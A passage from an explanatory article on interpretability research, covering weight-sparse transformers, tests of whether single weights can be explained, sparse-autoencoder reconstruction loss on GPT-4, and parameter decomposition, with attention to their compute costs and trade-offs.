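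A second circuit, which determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, led to a successful prediction. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and uses a high average to identify a list within a list. If the circuit works this way, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 but two among 100 give only 0.02. The full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability did too, which suggests that the sparse model's circuit can reveal something about ordinary models.

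These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for manual study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, many nodes still mix several concepts. The 16-fold figure also depends on the pruning method. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained its own dense and weight-sparse models to study this dependence and reached the conclusion given in its title.

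### Capability, readability and size

Gao and colleagues plot each model's loss on the training text against the average size of its circuits. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Along this capability-interpretability frontier, a designer can improve capability or interpretability only by giving up some of the other.

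A larger model improves the whole tradeoff between loss and circuit size. When the researchers widened the hidden state and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both improved. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron but more possible places to put them. Specifying which of *N* weights are nonzero takes roughly *L*₀ log *N* bits, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights, so the choice of connections can store information. Making *N* a thousand times larger adds about ten bits per nonzero weight.

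A designer can therefore get more readable circuits without increasing the loss by building a bigger, sparser model. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

Part of the reason is that the fastest circuits in an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, so when most of those numbers are scattered zeros, most of the work is wasted. The chip's general-purpose circuits can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the block-multiplying circuits. The training method also computes an update for every weight in order to decide which few to keep, and many neurons stop responding to any input during training.

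Better software and training methods could reduce the overhead. But Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not make scattered connections as efficient as dense ones, because each weight would need its own route through the chip. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

Even with more computing, Gao and colleagues have not yet been able to scale their models past tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep them interpretable. Steerling, by comparison, has about 8 billion weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it didn't help either.

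Even the direction of the trade-off depends on how one measures interpretability. In another test, Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values, as if it could only indicate whether a concept was present. This restriction generally did less harm to models with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. Those same models are less interpretable when judged by circuit size.

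Since a sparse model can't replace a large dense one, Gao and colleagues also tried using it to explain one. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one was correct. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest building a sparse model of this kind for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too much compute.

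### Can a person understand a single weight?

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across the full range of text a model was trained on. They removed one weight and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

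To test a guess, they restored the weight only where the function predicted it mattered, then only everywhere else, and measured how much of the damage each repair undid. A weight passes if the first repair undoes at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. The function may apply to at most half of the text, because restoring the weight everywhere would undo all the damage without explaining anything.

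Some of the weights came from Gao and colleagues' sparse model. Others came from a pair of models by Drori, one sparse and one dense, with the same design and the same training stories. Pythia-70m is a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | One sample of new text | Reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
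| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair is the fairest comparison, and by the stricter test its sparse model has about six times the share of explainable weights as its dense one. Yet at most 15% of the nonzero weights in either sparse model pass that test, although the paper's abstract gives a more favourable range of 12% to 31% explainable. Among the high-impact weights in the sparse models, about a quarter pass the stricter test. But the functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

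Other follow-ups try to make these models more efficient. Drori's sparse model keeps a dense output layer, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this gives a better trade-off than making every layer sparse. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* studies a related design that inserts very wide layers with few active units into a narrower transformer, and tries to make those layers run efficiently.

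In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that weight-sparse training is still unstable, scales poorly and needs substantially more compute than ordinary training. They describe better results for a milder restriction, which makes each attention layer draw on only a few earlier tokens. Models trained or adapted this way perform close to the originals, perhaps because many of the connections in ordinary attention layers were redundant. The drawbacks of sparsity therefore depend on which connections a designer removes.

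### What a learned dictionary loses

Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the concepts for some of the image classifiers, can also rewrite a language model's hidden state in terms of a learned dictionary of features. In the version described by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the hidden state *x* passes through two steps:

*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*)), and then *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

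The matrix *W* scores every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix *D* then rebuilds the hidden state from the few remaining features, and *b* is a learned constant. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*.

The rebuilt state is never exact. To find out how much the errors matter, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They replaced the hidden state at one layer with its rebuilt version and ran the rest of the model on it. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

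The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage it does with the damage from setting the hidden state to zero. Zeroing the hidden state ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. That gap is large in terms of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. At the rate Guide Labs measured for its ordinary left-to-right models, a model with a loss of 2.18 would need about four times as much compute to reach 2.

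This tenfold loss differs from a weight-sparse model's because it need not affect users. Researchers who study GPT-4 with a dictionary can leave the original hidden state in place. The loss measures how much of the model's ability the dictionary fails to capture. It would reduce the model's accuracy only if someone required the model to work through the dictionary's features alone.

The dictionary's factor of 10 in compute also isn't directly comparable to the factor of 100 to 1,000 for sparse weights. The dictionary replaces the hidden state at only one layer, and replacing it at many layers would probably lose more. It also doesn't explain how the model computes one layer's features from another's, which the sparse circuits do show. But the dictionary works on a model far too large for weight-sparse training.

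Dictionaries may require more compute as models grow. With the same number of active features, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues needed larger dictionaries to reconstruct the hidden states of larger models equally well, and adding features to the dictionary improved reconstruction less in those models.

The 10% figure seems to be the most recent one measured in compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cites it, and tries to reduce the loss by adapting the language model to its autoencoder. More recent work tends to report reconstruction errors instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) removes the direction in which the hidden state varies most, trains the autoencoder on the rest and adds that direction back. This lowered the error on the rest by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. These percentages don't translate directly into compute,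 because some errors affect the model's predictions much more than others.

A newer method takes apart a trained model's weights instead of its hidden states. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. The remainder could contain whatever the pieces miss, as the residual can in Steerling. They therefore train the pieces so that the model still works when the remainder and any pieces a given input doesn't need are switched off, even in the most damaging combinations. They used the pieces to make a predictable edit to how a model writes emoticons. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, which makes it much smaller than GPT-4.
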